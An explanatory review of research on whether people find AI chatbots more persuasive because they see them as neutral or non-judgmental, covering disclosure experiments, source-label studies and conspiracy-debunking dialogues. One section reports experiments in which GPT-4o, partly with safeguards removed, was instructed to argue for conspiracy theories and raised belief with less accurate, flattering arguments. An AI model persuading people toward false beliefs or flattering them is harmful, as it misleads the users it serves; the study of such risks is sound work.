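# Does perceived neutrality or non-judgment make AI more persuasive?

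## The claim and the disclosure experiments behind it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, in recent years usually a chatbot built on a large language model, to try to change what people believe or do. Researchers in psychology, political science and communication study how often it succeeds and why. One proposed reason is that people may see a machine as impartial and feel that it cannot look down on them, so they resist its arguments less than they would resist the same arguments from a person. The question matters because chatbots can shift beliefs that are thought to be hard to change. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that DebunkBot, their chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory the user believes, lowered belief in that theory by about a fifth on average.

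A result like that doesn't show why the chatbot persuaded people. It may have succeeded because people thought it fair, or because it could answer each of their points with a specific fact. Perceived fairness might also play a smaller part. People may have to see the chatbot as fair before they will consider the arguments that change their minds. Or perceived fairness could accompany belief change without causing it, since people who have just changed their minds have some reason to think well of whoever persuaded them.

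### From a label to a changed mind

The explanation is a causal chain. Believing that the speaker is a machine leads a person to expect less bias, or less judgment, than from a human. That expectation lowers the person's defences, so they think up fewer counterarguments, question the speaker's motives less, and worry less about losing the argument. As a result, they change their belief more.

The chain has two versions, which are easy to confuse. Perceived neutrality is the belief that a source has no side, bias or stake in the matter, whether or not that is true. Perceived non-judgment is the belief that the source will not think less of you for what you say or concede. Different things should weaken each belief. If users learn that a company trained its chatbot to favour one political party, they would probably stop thinking it neutral, but they may feel as safe as before admitting a mistake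 to it. If the chatbot begins to scold them, they may feel less safe admitting mistakes but still think it has no side.

The neutrality version relies on the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is objective, accurate and free of motives. Definitions often include security as well. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) describes the heuristic as the idea that machines are more objective, precise and secure than humans. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational user interfaces such as chatbots, cites Sundar and Kim's finding that people who believed more strongly in the heuristic were also more likely to give such an interface personal information. This finding fits the theory but does not isolate neutrality, because someone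 may trust a machine to keep a secret without trusting it to be even-handed about immigration.

Believing that a speaker is neutral might weaken resistance by reducing reactance, the resistance that arises when people feel someone is trying to limit their freedom to think or choose. Jack Brehm, the psychologist who introduced the idea in the 1960s, argued that people under such pressure try to restore that freedom, for instance by holding more firmly to the opinion under attack. A machine that seems to have no agenda may not provoke this reaction the way a speaker with an obvious agenda does. But the theory doesn't exempt machines, and a chatbot that pushes hard could provoke as much reactance as a human campaigner.

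The non-judgment version rests more on face threat, a term from the politeness theory of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. It means a threat to a person's wish to be approved of or left free to decide. Correcting someone threatens both wishes, because it implies that they got something wrong and presses them to change. Conceding the point can feel like a small defeat in front of another person, but it may involve no loss of face when only a program is present.

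Researchers call lower perceived bias or lower face threat a mediator in this chain, meaning a step through which a cause is thought to produce its effect. A moderator is a trait or condition, such as prior trust in AI, with which the size of an effect varies. If a machine label reassures people who already trust AI and alarms those who do not, prior trust moderates the label's effect, and the average over both groups may be near zero even though the label affects each group.

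Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can show that people expect less bias or judgment from machines by asking them, preferably after randomly assigning them to a human or AI speaker. To show that this expectation lowers defensiveness, they have to change the expectation and then measure counterarguing, anger or fear of looking bad. The last link, from lower defensiveness to changed belief, is the hardest to establish. A correlation between the two is weak evidence, because a good argument may both persuade people and leave them less defensive. Researchers need to alter defensiveness itself, keep the arguments the same, and measure belief before and after.

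A label experiment tests the whole chain. Researchers take the same messages, or messages from the same system, and randomly tell participants that they come from an AI or a human. Only this source label differs, and it may be false. If the AI label produces more belief change, something about believing the speaker is a machine made the messages more persuasive. If it doesn't, the chain might still be at work, with another process cancelling its effect. For example, people could fear a machine's judgment less but also trust its competence less.

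### The virtual interviewer of 2014

An early experiment on the non-judgment idea came from health care, where patients often hide embarrassing symptoms. Earlier research had found that people reveal more on a computer form than in traditional formats. But a form lacks human warmth, which also gets people to talk. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) wanted to know whether an animated interviewer could provide that warmth without the fear of being judged. They distinguished the "mere presence" of another person in the room from the "mere belief" that another person is observing and judging the answers, and set out to vary only the belief.

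Everyone in the experiment spoke with the same on-screen character, a virtual woman called Ellie, who nodded, offered sympathy and asked follow-up questions. She began with easy topics such as where the participant came from, then asked about sleep and symptoms, and ended with something pleasant. According to Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, the harder questions included asking participants about something they felt guilty about and an event they would like to erase from memory.

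The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that it worked like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them on a screen and choose its replies. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity and that no one else would be in the room. Regardless of what participants had been told, software controlled the character in some sessions and a hidden operator controlled it in the rest, so some participants in each group were wrong about who or what was choosing the replies. The operators picked from a fixed library of questions and responses and did not know what each participant believed.

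They recruited 239 adults through the classified-ad site Craigslist, and 154 remained after the main exclusions. The researchers dropped 21 sessions in which the operator had learned what the participant believed. They also dropped everyone who, when asked afterwards, misidentified what they had supposedly talked to. By subtraction, that was at least 64 people, over a quarter of the sample. They were removed after random assignment because of how they responded to it. People who accept what they are told about their conversation partner may differ from people who see through it, so the remaining groups are no longer strictly random.

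After the interview, participants filled in a scale of fear of negative evaluation, adapted to ask whether they had been afraid of the interviewer noticing their shortcomings. Those who believed a computer controlled the character averaged 16.54, while those who believed a hidden human did averaged 18.61. On impression management, a measure of how far people describe themselves in implausibly flattering terms, the averages were 56.29 and 59.76, a difference at the conventional threshold of significance (p = .05). Who actually controlled the character made no significant difference to either score, although participants found the automated version less usable because it made more errors.

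The size of the effect on fear needs correcting. Gratch and colleagues give it as d = 0.75, where Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Their own figures imply about half of that. The means differ by 2.07 points. With 134 usable answers, or about 67 per group, the standard errors of 0.69 and 0.63 translate (multiplying each by $\sqrt{67}$) into standard deviations of roughly 5.6 and 5.2, so

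$$d \approx \frac{18.61 - 16.54}{5.4} \approx 0.38.$$

The test statistic, F(1, 130) = 4.90, also gives a d of about 0.39, since for two groups of similar size $d \approx 2\sqrt{F/df} = 2\sqrt{4.90/130} \approx 0.39$. The same formula reproduces the paper's two effect sizes for usability, 0.30 and 0.52, so the 0.75 is probably an error. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.39, a random person from the hidden-human group would report more fear than a random person from the computer group about 61 times in 100. With a d of 0.75, it would be about 70 times in 100.

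All of this rests on questionnaires, and a person may feel at ease without revealing anything. The journal version, *It's Only a Computer: Virtual Humans Increase Willingness to Disclose* (2014), led by Gale Lucas, partly addresses this problem. According to *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), published by the authors' own institute, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, human coders rated participants who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose. The assessment also used facial-expression software. Abrams adds that these participants' faces showed more intense signs of sadness. She also mentions that a human researcher later reviewed the videos whatever participants had believed, so the sense of safety that helped them open up was not entirely justified.

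The experiment has two large gaps as evidence about persuasion. It never varied whether the speaker seemed unbiased, since Ellie took no position on anything, whether participants were told a computer or a person controlled her. It also didn't separate non-judgment from privacy, because the person supposedly controlling her was a stranger in the next room, watching and listening in real time. Participants' remarks support both explanations. One who thought a computer controlled Ellie said that a human being "would be judgmental". One who thought a person did said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The second remark is about surveillance, which anyone might want to avoid, whether a person or a computer is asking the questions. The institute's *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans* (2014) reports that Lucas similarly attributed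 the effect to participants feeling that nobody was currently observing their responses.

The other gap is that nobody in these experiments tried to persuade the participants, who heard no argument against anything they believed. Telling an interviewer that you sleep badly is not much like telling an opponent that you were wrong. The finding on impression management could even mean that machines are less persuasive than people. People sometimes seem persuaded by each other when they are only agreeing to be polite, and someone who cares less about making a good impression on a machine should also find it easier to tell the machine that its argument is unconvincing.

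### Less fear, but not always more disclosure

Later studies have found fairly consistently that people expect less judgment from machines. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people disclosed personal matters to a chatbot or a human, in a more or a less empathetic variant, and feared judgment less from the chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what sharing it with an AI and with a human stranger would be like. Participants expected the human to be more judgmental by 1.32 scale points (d = 0.71).

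Shi and colleagues also asked participants which partner they would prefer. Those who chose the AI expected a much larger gap in judgment than average (d = 1.17), while the 615 who chose the human thought the two equally non-judgmental. The expected difference in judgment was among the stronger predictors of the choice, second only to the expected difference in emotional support. So the belief that machines do not judge is common but far from universal, and a study that recruits people who already like talking to chatbots will overestimate how common it is in the population.

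People who fear judgment less may not reveal more. Participants in *Digital Confessions* feared the chatbot's judgment less than the human's, but they reported disclosing equally intimate things to both. They also trusted the human more. The analysis only partly supports the idea that this greater trust offset the lower fear of the chatbot's judgment, because perceived anonymity was the only variable with a direct effect on how intimate the disclosures were. In the 2014 study, by contrast, lower fear of judgment and greater disclosure seemed to go together.

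The closest repeat of the 2014 manipulation points in the opposite direction. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had each participant talk to the same kind of chatbot twice, once described truthfully and once presented as a human. People disclosed more to the supposed human and found it more comforting, though they rated the openly labelled chatbot as friendlier and wrote to it with more sentiment. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that the study had 22 participants, which is too few to settle anything, and that most of them suspected both partners were chatbots. The questions covered work, health, social life and personal goals, which gave people little to be ashamed of and so little reason to prefer a listener who could not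 judge them. Still, Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI built more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human.

Alsaad and colleagues chose a topic with much more stigma. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The script was the same for everyone, but the doctor was either there in person, a human typing through a computer, or a chatbot. Participants felt no less inhibited with the chatbot. Their willingness to disclose, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, was 4.78 face to face, 4.23 with the typing doctor and 3.85 with the chatbot. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but only the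 difference between the chatbot and the face-to-face doctor was statistically significant. The difference between the chatbot and the typing doctor, which isolates the effect of the machine, was not (0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.83). That comparison was also a weak test. The consultation was imagined, so participants had no real embarrassment for a chatbot to relieve, and many seem not to have believed that the typing doctor was human. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, the typing-doctor group averaged 5.12 out of 7, against 5.92 for the chatbot group.

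When people disclose more to a machine than to a person, the subject tends to be one they find awkward. In *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018) had 55 Japanese students go through one interview with a virtual agent and another with an experienced clinical psychologist. The students felt more rapport with the psychologist and reported more symptoms to him overall, but they told the agent more about sexual symptoms. The psychologist's interview was longer and covered past as well as current symptoms, which makes the overall count hard to interpret and the greater disclosure of sexual symptoms to the agent more notable. Social anxiety may work in a similar way. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (2025) cites one earlier study in which people shared more with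 a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which talking with a robot was less tense, which benefited socially anxious participants. These findings suggest that the effect depends on how sensitive the topic is and how anxious the person is, and both would matter for persuasion too. For example, people may find it easier to tell a machine about a conspiracy belief they know others ridicule.

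Even when people disclose more to a virtual interviewer than through an alternative, non-judgment may not be the reason. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, compared three ways of asking National Guard members back from Afghanistan about post-traumatic stress: the official military questionnaire, an anonymised copy of it, and a virtual interviewer. The 24 whose data were usable reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. A larger second sample showed a similar effect that only approached significance. No human interviewer took part, so the study cannot show whether people disclose more to a machine than to a human. Because an anonymous form cannot judge anyone either, Lucas and colleagues attribute the extra disclosure to rapport, meaning the interviewer's humanlike attentiveness. In the first sample, the interview also came after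 the anonymised form and used slightly reworded questions, so being asked a second time may explain some of the difference.

No pooled estimate yet settles how much more people disclose when they believe the listener is a machine. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a meta-analysis of 21 quantitative studies, examines which factors are associated with more disclosure to AI and what psychological outcomes may follow, rather than whether people would have told a human less.

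The finding that most weakens the non-judgment version is that the AI's advantage seems to shrink once people start talking. Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to five minutes of text chat with an AI or another participant, told them which it was, and instructed both kinds of partner to be supportive. Afterwards, people rated the AI 0.52 points more non-judgmental than they had expected, and the human 1.23 points more. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since ratings of the AI started higher and had less room to rise. But if the initial gap of 1.32 points held for the people who went on to chat, five minutes of chat closed about half of it, which suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from people expecting humans to be more judgmental than they turned out to be.

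## How people rate machine persuaders for bias, threat and trust

The virtual interviewer of 2014 never argued with anyone, so the disclosure experiments cannot show how people see a machine that is trying to change their minds. The best evidence that they see it as fairer than a person comes from four experiments in *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025). All four were preregistered, meaning the plans were recorded before the data were collected. In each experiment, everyone read the same message arguing against their own position on a political issue, and only the source label differed. The conference version, which reports each study's results, gives a total of 2,116 people, although its four samples add up to 2,100. Another version gives a total of 2,061. These discrepancies are too small to affect the findings.

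The first two experiments used a message about universal healthcare. In Study 1A (457 people), the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to another participant in the study. In Study 1B (449 people), they replaced the fellow participant with an expert on the topic. These were the average ratings in the conference version:

| Rating | ChatGPT (1A) | Fellow participant (1A) | ChatGPT (1B) | Expert (1B) |
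|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Persuasive intent | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

ChatGPT was rated better than the human on all three measures in both experiments, and every difference was statistically significant. Its scores hardly changed between experiments, but the human scores did. People suspected the expert of wanting to persuade them much more than they suspected the fellow participant, so the gap in perceived persuasive intent was 1.28 points with the expert and 0.42 with the participant. How much fairer a machine looks therefore depends a good deal on which human it is compared with.

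People also thought ChatGPT had some wish to persuade them, with an average rating of 5.17. The conference paper doesn't give the length of the scale, but that score would be above the midpoint of a seven-point or nine-point scale. The machine heuristic in its pure form would predict a much lower score. Zakary Tormala's explanation is partly about people's low opinion of human opponents. In Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala says that people assume someone on the other side is uninformed and biased and just wants to win, so they tend to dismiss what that person says.

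### Receptive compared with whom, and to what?

The choice of human comparator matters more in the last two experiments, which supply the main evidence on receptiveness. Study 2 (529 people) attributed a message about vaccination to Google's Bard or to a social media influencer. Study 3 (665 people) attributed a message about gun control to PaLM 2, another Google model, or to an advocacy group. In both, people were more receptive to the message and more willing to share it when they thought an AI had produced it. In Study 2 they were also more willing to look for more information.

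An advocacy group exists to take a side, and many people assume that influencers are selling something, so readers may have marked these sources down for their agendas without giving the AI any special credit. A comparison with a human who had no obvious stake, such as a reference librarian, would test the neutrality explanation better. Study 1A came closest by comparing ChatGPT with a fellow participant, and people still saw ChatGPT as less biased. The conference version gives no receptiveness scores for that comparison, although Walsh describes the first two experiments as showing greater receptiveness too. Looking like a machine isn't always an advantage, either. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) concludes that chatbots lowered such beliefs despite, rather than because of, people seeing them as AI.

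In Study 2, Lu and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis and concluded that perceptions of bias, informativeness and persuasive intent drove the gains in receptiveness. Only bias and intent relate to neutrality. Someone may listen to a chatbot because it seems knowledgeable, whatever they think of its motives. The researchers also randomly assigned only the label, not the perceptions. A reader who liked the message more for some other reason might have rated its source as fairer and also reported feeling more receptive, which would appear as mediation in the analysis.

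Receptiveness is also a long way from persuasion, because people can willingly hear out a case that they go on to reject. Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change preliminary, and the conference version has no figures for it. The closest result concerns feelings about opponents. In Study 3, people who thought the message came from PaLM 2 rated the other side at 40.52 on a feeling thermometer, where higher scores mean warmer feelings, against 36.03 for those who thought it came from the advocacy group (p = .02). The paper gives no standard deviations, but the p-value and the sample size allow a rough estimate. If the groups were about equal in size, p = .02 corresponds to a t of about 2.33, and

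$$d \approx \frac{2t}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{2 \times 2.33}{\sqrt{665}} \approx 0.18.$$

With an effect of this size, a random person from the AI condition would feel warmer towards the other side than a random person from the advocacy group condition about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

Tormala told Walsh that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", so an AI label could make people more open to misinformation as well as to accurate information.

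### DebunkBot and the people who trust AI

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), measured belief change directly. They asked Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who leaned towards believing it and randomly assigned about 60% of them to a three-round conversation in which the same model, given their reasons and rating, tried to talk them out of the theory. The rest, the control group, chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

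In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief.

Everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI. The study cannot show whether this knowledge helped, because no one had the same conversation believing they were talking to a human. Costello and colleagues had reason to expect it to hurt, since they cite earlier work in which people were less receptive to corrections, advice and persuasion labeled as coming from AI. They told participants the truth anyway to avoid deceiving them. They attribute the persuasion to the chatbot's ability to answer each person's specific evidence with facts, but they add that every conversation mixed argument with social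 cues, which makes the psychological process hard to confirm.

The researchers tested about a dozen traits as possible moderators, including age, education, politics, religiosity and experience with AI. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger effects, which seems to support the trust explanation. But a separate analysis estimated the effect for people with different combinations of traits, and among those with minimal trust in AI, the estimates ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points. The median was 9.8, more than half of the average effect in either study, so most of the persuasion did not require people to trust AI much beforehand.

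Even the remainder may not be an effect of trust. Suppose a chatbot lowers belief by 15 points among people who trust AI and by 10 points among people who don't. If trust causes the extra 5 points, persuading the second group to trust AI should increase their drop to 15 points. But some people may be more willing to accept expert evidence in general, which makes them both trust AI more and change their minds more. In that case, raising the second group's trust would leave their drop at 10 points. A moderation analysis would give the same result in both cases, because nobody randomly assigned trust. Adjusting for other traits, as Costello and colleagues did, helps only with the traits they measured.

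The result for institutional trust makes this alternative more plausible. Much of the evidence against conspiracy theories comes from governments, courts, universities and news organisations. People who trust these institutions should find that evidence stronger whether a chatbot, a friend or a leaflet presents it. The timing of the measurement is also a problem, because the researchers asked about trust in AI before the conversation but about institutional trust only afterwards, and only in the second study. Someone who has just stopped believing that the government staged an attack may trust the government more as a result. The people who changed most would then report high trust even if they had started with no more than anyone else.

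Trust is also broader than perceived neutrality. A person may trust a chatbot because it is usually right about recipes and spreadsheets, and have no opinion on whether it takes sides.

### When the ratings follow the conversation

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which they knew to be an AI. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

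After the conversation, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it had promoted the conspiracy theory than when it had debunked it (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also found it more collaborative and less adversarial when it had promoted the theory (0.82 against 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2), and said it had told them more that they had not heard before. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale when the model promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it debunked it. The second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, found the same pattern.

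Because the researchers randomly assigned the side the AI took, the conversation must have caused these differences. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the AI flattered their judgment when it argued for the theory and challenged it when it argued against. People's opinion of a chatbot after a conversation partly reflects what it told them, so a researcher who finds that persuaded people think well of the chatbot has learned little about what persuaded them. The AI that promoted theories got better ratings but had no clear advantage in persuasion. Large changes of mind, of 40 points or more, were twice as common after debunking (16% of people) as after promotion (8%).

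Ratings of bias, by contrast, were almost the same whichever side the AI argued (0.14 and 0.19 on a scale from −2 to 2), even though it was following instructions to argue one side and, according to an automated fact-check, its claims were less accurate when it promoted the theory. Both averages are close to the midpoint, so on the whole people saw the AI as neither notably biased nor notably unbiased. It still moved their beliefs by 12 to 14 points, so seeing a chatbot as especially neutral can't be a requirement for changes of that size.

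In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, which did change how persuasive it was. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment, while debunking remained about as effective as before. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory at all, but the effect also shrank by about two thirds in conversations where it did argue for it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI in both experiments, so the label cannot explain the difference.

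The 2026 experiments also weaken the earlier finding on trust, because people's trust in AI before the conversation did not consistently moderate the effects. The test differed somewhat from the one in 2024, since it compared two persuasive conversations with each other and had no neutral control group.

Political interests may affect how impartial people think AI is, even before it has argued anything. *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* (Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina, 2025) studied attitudes to AI in policy-making. Liberals found AI more impartial when the policy in question leaned conservative, and conservatives found it more impartial when the policy leaned liberal. The paper's explanation is that people welcome AI where it might disrupt a status quo they dislike. If so, some people call AI impartial because they hope it will help their side. The pattern may not be general. In *Prior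 beliefs & automated fact checking*, people's ratings of a fact-checking system's bias correlated with their trust in AI, but not significantly with their prior stance on the issue. That stance did strongly predict how much they still endorsed the misinformation after the system had corrected it.

### Whom people choose to hear from

Researchers can keep the conversation from influencing the ratings by asking people to choose a source before they hear anything. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports three such studies. In the first, 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In the second, 284 people did an incentivised political fact-checking task. They preferred to consult AI over a political opponent (d = 0.47) and even over someone on their own side (d = 0.23), although they recognised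 that all the sources were equally competent. In the third, 277 people sorted shapes, a task where politics was irrelevant. They preferred AI to a political opponent (d = 0.19), but not to someone on their own side.

This is better evidence for perceived neutrality than most ratings provide. Perceived competence cannot easily explain the choices in the second study, and people preferred AI to their own side only where partisanship could distort the answer. According to *Laura Globig*, Fordham University's profile of a researcher who worked on the studies, this pattern suggests that people are aware of potential human bias. A computational model fitted to the decisions indicated that people built up a case against the partisan advisers as they deliberated, rather than starting out inclined towards AI. This again suggests that AI was favoured partly because people counted partisanship against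 the human advisers. The studies measured whom people consulted, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

The preference for AI disappears when people choose news. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented social media posts, randomly varying features such as the outlet, the author and the slant of the headline. They asked half the participants which post was more trustworthy and the other half which they would rather read. The outlets were Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News and a fictitious "AI News" that supposedly worked without human intervention. People picked a post as more trustworthy 64% of the time when it came from an outlet on their own side, 41% when it came from AI News, and 40% when it came from an outlet on the opposing side. If the outlet made no difference, each figure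 would be 50%. Even people who generally trusted AI rated AI News about as poorly as the opposing outlet.

The unfamiliar name may have counted against AI News. But labelling an article's author as human instead of AI also made people 11 percentage points more likely to trust it. CBS News, included as the neutral outlet, also did better than AI News, so people who wanted news without a partisan slant apparently had a human source they liked more. These results may differ from those of the fact-checking study because the alternatives there were individual partisans, while here they included professional newsrooms. Checking a single claim may also seem a more suitable job for a machine than deciding what is news.

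### When a campaign sends the machine

If AI is more persuasive because people see it as neutral, a political chatbot should provoke less reactance than a human campaigner. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact them. The descriptions differed in whether a human or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and in whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

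The AI made the contact feel slightly more threatening to people's freedom to form their own opinions, by 0.19 points in the US and 0.27 in the UK on a seven-point scale. It also made the contact less acceptable, by 0.58 and 0.55 points, and worsened people's view of the organisation behind it. The stated aim affected the sense of threat much more, with contact meant to persuade feeling 0.87 points more threatening than contact meant to inform in the US and 0.79 in the UK. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that reactance mainly explains the dislike of persuasion, while the dislike of AI reflects a feeling that campaigns should not hand this work to machines.

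These results do not flatly contradict those of Lu and colleagues. Their participants read a message from ChatGPT or another model, and no organisation with an interest in the issue was behind it. Here, a campaign that disagreed with the participant had deployed the chatbot. People may give an AI the benefit of the doubt when it doesn't seem to represent anyone, but not when they can see who is using it.

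The participants judged a description of a chatbot, which may seem worse than actually talking to one. They were no less willing to take part when the conversation would be with an AI rather than a human, although willingness was low throughout. Among British participants, the more people tended to avoid political conversations, the less extra threat they felt from the chatbot relative to a human, and the more willing they were to talk to it relative to a human. This fits the idea that some people avoid political arguments because they fear how the other person will react. Neither pattern was statistically significant in the American sample.

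## The same arguments under an AI label and a human label

If people lower their guard because they think they are talking to a machine, telling them the same machine is a human should make it less persuasive. Label experiments test this prediction directly.

Contests between chatbots and people are a poor substitute for experiments that change only the label, because the two sides write different things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI shifted political attitudes 4.1 points more than elite competitive debaters who had practised against it. This advantage fell to zero when the AI had to write at human length and speed, which suggests that it came from the amount of information rather than people's beliefs about machines. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel,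 2025) pooled seven studies and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02, on a scale close to Cohen's d). But those studies compared AI-generated with human-generated content, so they don't isolate the effect of the label either.

These comparisons also require the label to change what people believe about the speaker. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, put a prominent AI label on a political chatbot for some of their 1,500 British participants. Attitudes shifted by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, but 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, added a note crediting ChatGPT to short nutrition texts, but only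 41.5% of the people who read those versions noticed it.

### An AI or an "expert"

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested the DebunkBot method under both labels. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and the others they were talking to an "expert". Separately, they had the model write either in a neutral style or like a human in conversation.

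Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and the other beliefs fell by about 5. The label, the tone and any combination of the two made no significant difference to either drop (all p > .25).

A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small, so Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. It favoured a model without label or tone by about 518,000 to 1. The larger model had six extra terms (label, tone and their interactions), and the Bayes factor combines the evidence against all six. If spread evenly, that is about 9 to 1 against each term ($518{,}000^{1/6} \approx 9$). This is still fair evidence against a label effect, but the article gives no confidence interval for the label alone, so readers can't tell how large an effect the data rule out.

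The human label was also weak, because "expert" only implied a human. Answering an open-ended question at the end, 45% of the expert group used words showing that they thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues reran the analysis without the people who had detected the AI and still found no effect. They acknowledge that this check is imperfect, because it sorts people by something that happened after random assignment. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind at all.

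None of these checks accounts for expertise. Suppose seeming neutral adds 3 points to an AI's effect, and being called an expert adds 3 points to a human's. The two groups would then change by the same amount, even though neutrality helped the AI. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result means only that source effects were not a limiting factor in this setting, not that they never matter.

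### Taking expertise out of the comparison

Adding a third label can separate the effect of seeming human from the effect of seeming expert. In *Artificial Influence?*, a preregistered study by Natasha Goel and colleagues, 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief talked with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told them that their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Participants became less certain of their belief under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate version.

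The expert label produced significantly more belief change than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not. This result is harder for the neutrality explanation to account for than Boissin's, because a fellow respondent who disagrees with you has no special expertise and has already taken a side. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people see ChatGPT as less biased than a fellow participant, so the ChatGPT label should have had an advantage if that perception helps to change minds. People who saw AI as more objective were also not significantly more persuaded under the ChatGPT label. Goel (2025) writes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that the AI label neither hindered nor increased persuasion. But the results don't establish that the expert label was more persuasive than the ChatGPT label, because two effects of similar size can fall on opposite sides of the significance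 threshold.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, provide the most precise estimate. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They credited the message to an "expert AI model" or a human "policy expert", or named no source. Because they called both sources experts, expertise was better balanced than in Boissin's study, although the word may count for more when it describes a person. Most participants believed the label they saw, with 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group accepting it.

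The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The AI label produced 1.04 points less change than the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80). The AI label could therefore have reduced the effect by almost 3 points, or 30% of the average, but it probably didn't increase it by more than 0.8 points, or about 8%. Among people who believed their label, the estimated difference was −1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10), so any benefit from the AI label was probably no more than 0.1 points. Older participants reacted 3.13 points more negatively to the AI label than to the human label.

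However, these messages were a weak test of whether perceived neutrality makes AI more persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that few people discuss and that do not divide the parties, so readers had little reason to be defensive. The messages also did not test whether AI is more persuasive because people feel less judged by it, since people reading a written message don't have to concede anything to anyone.

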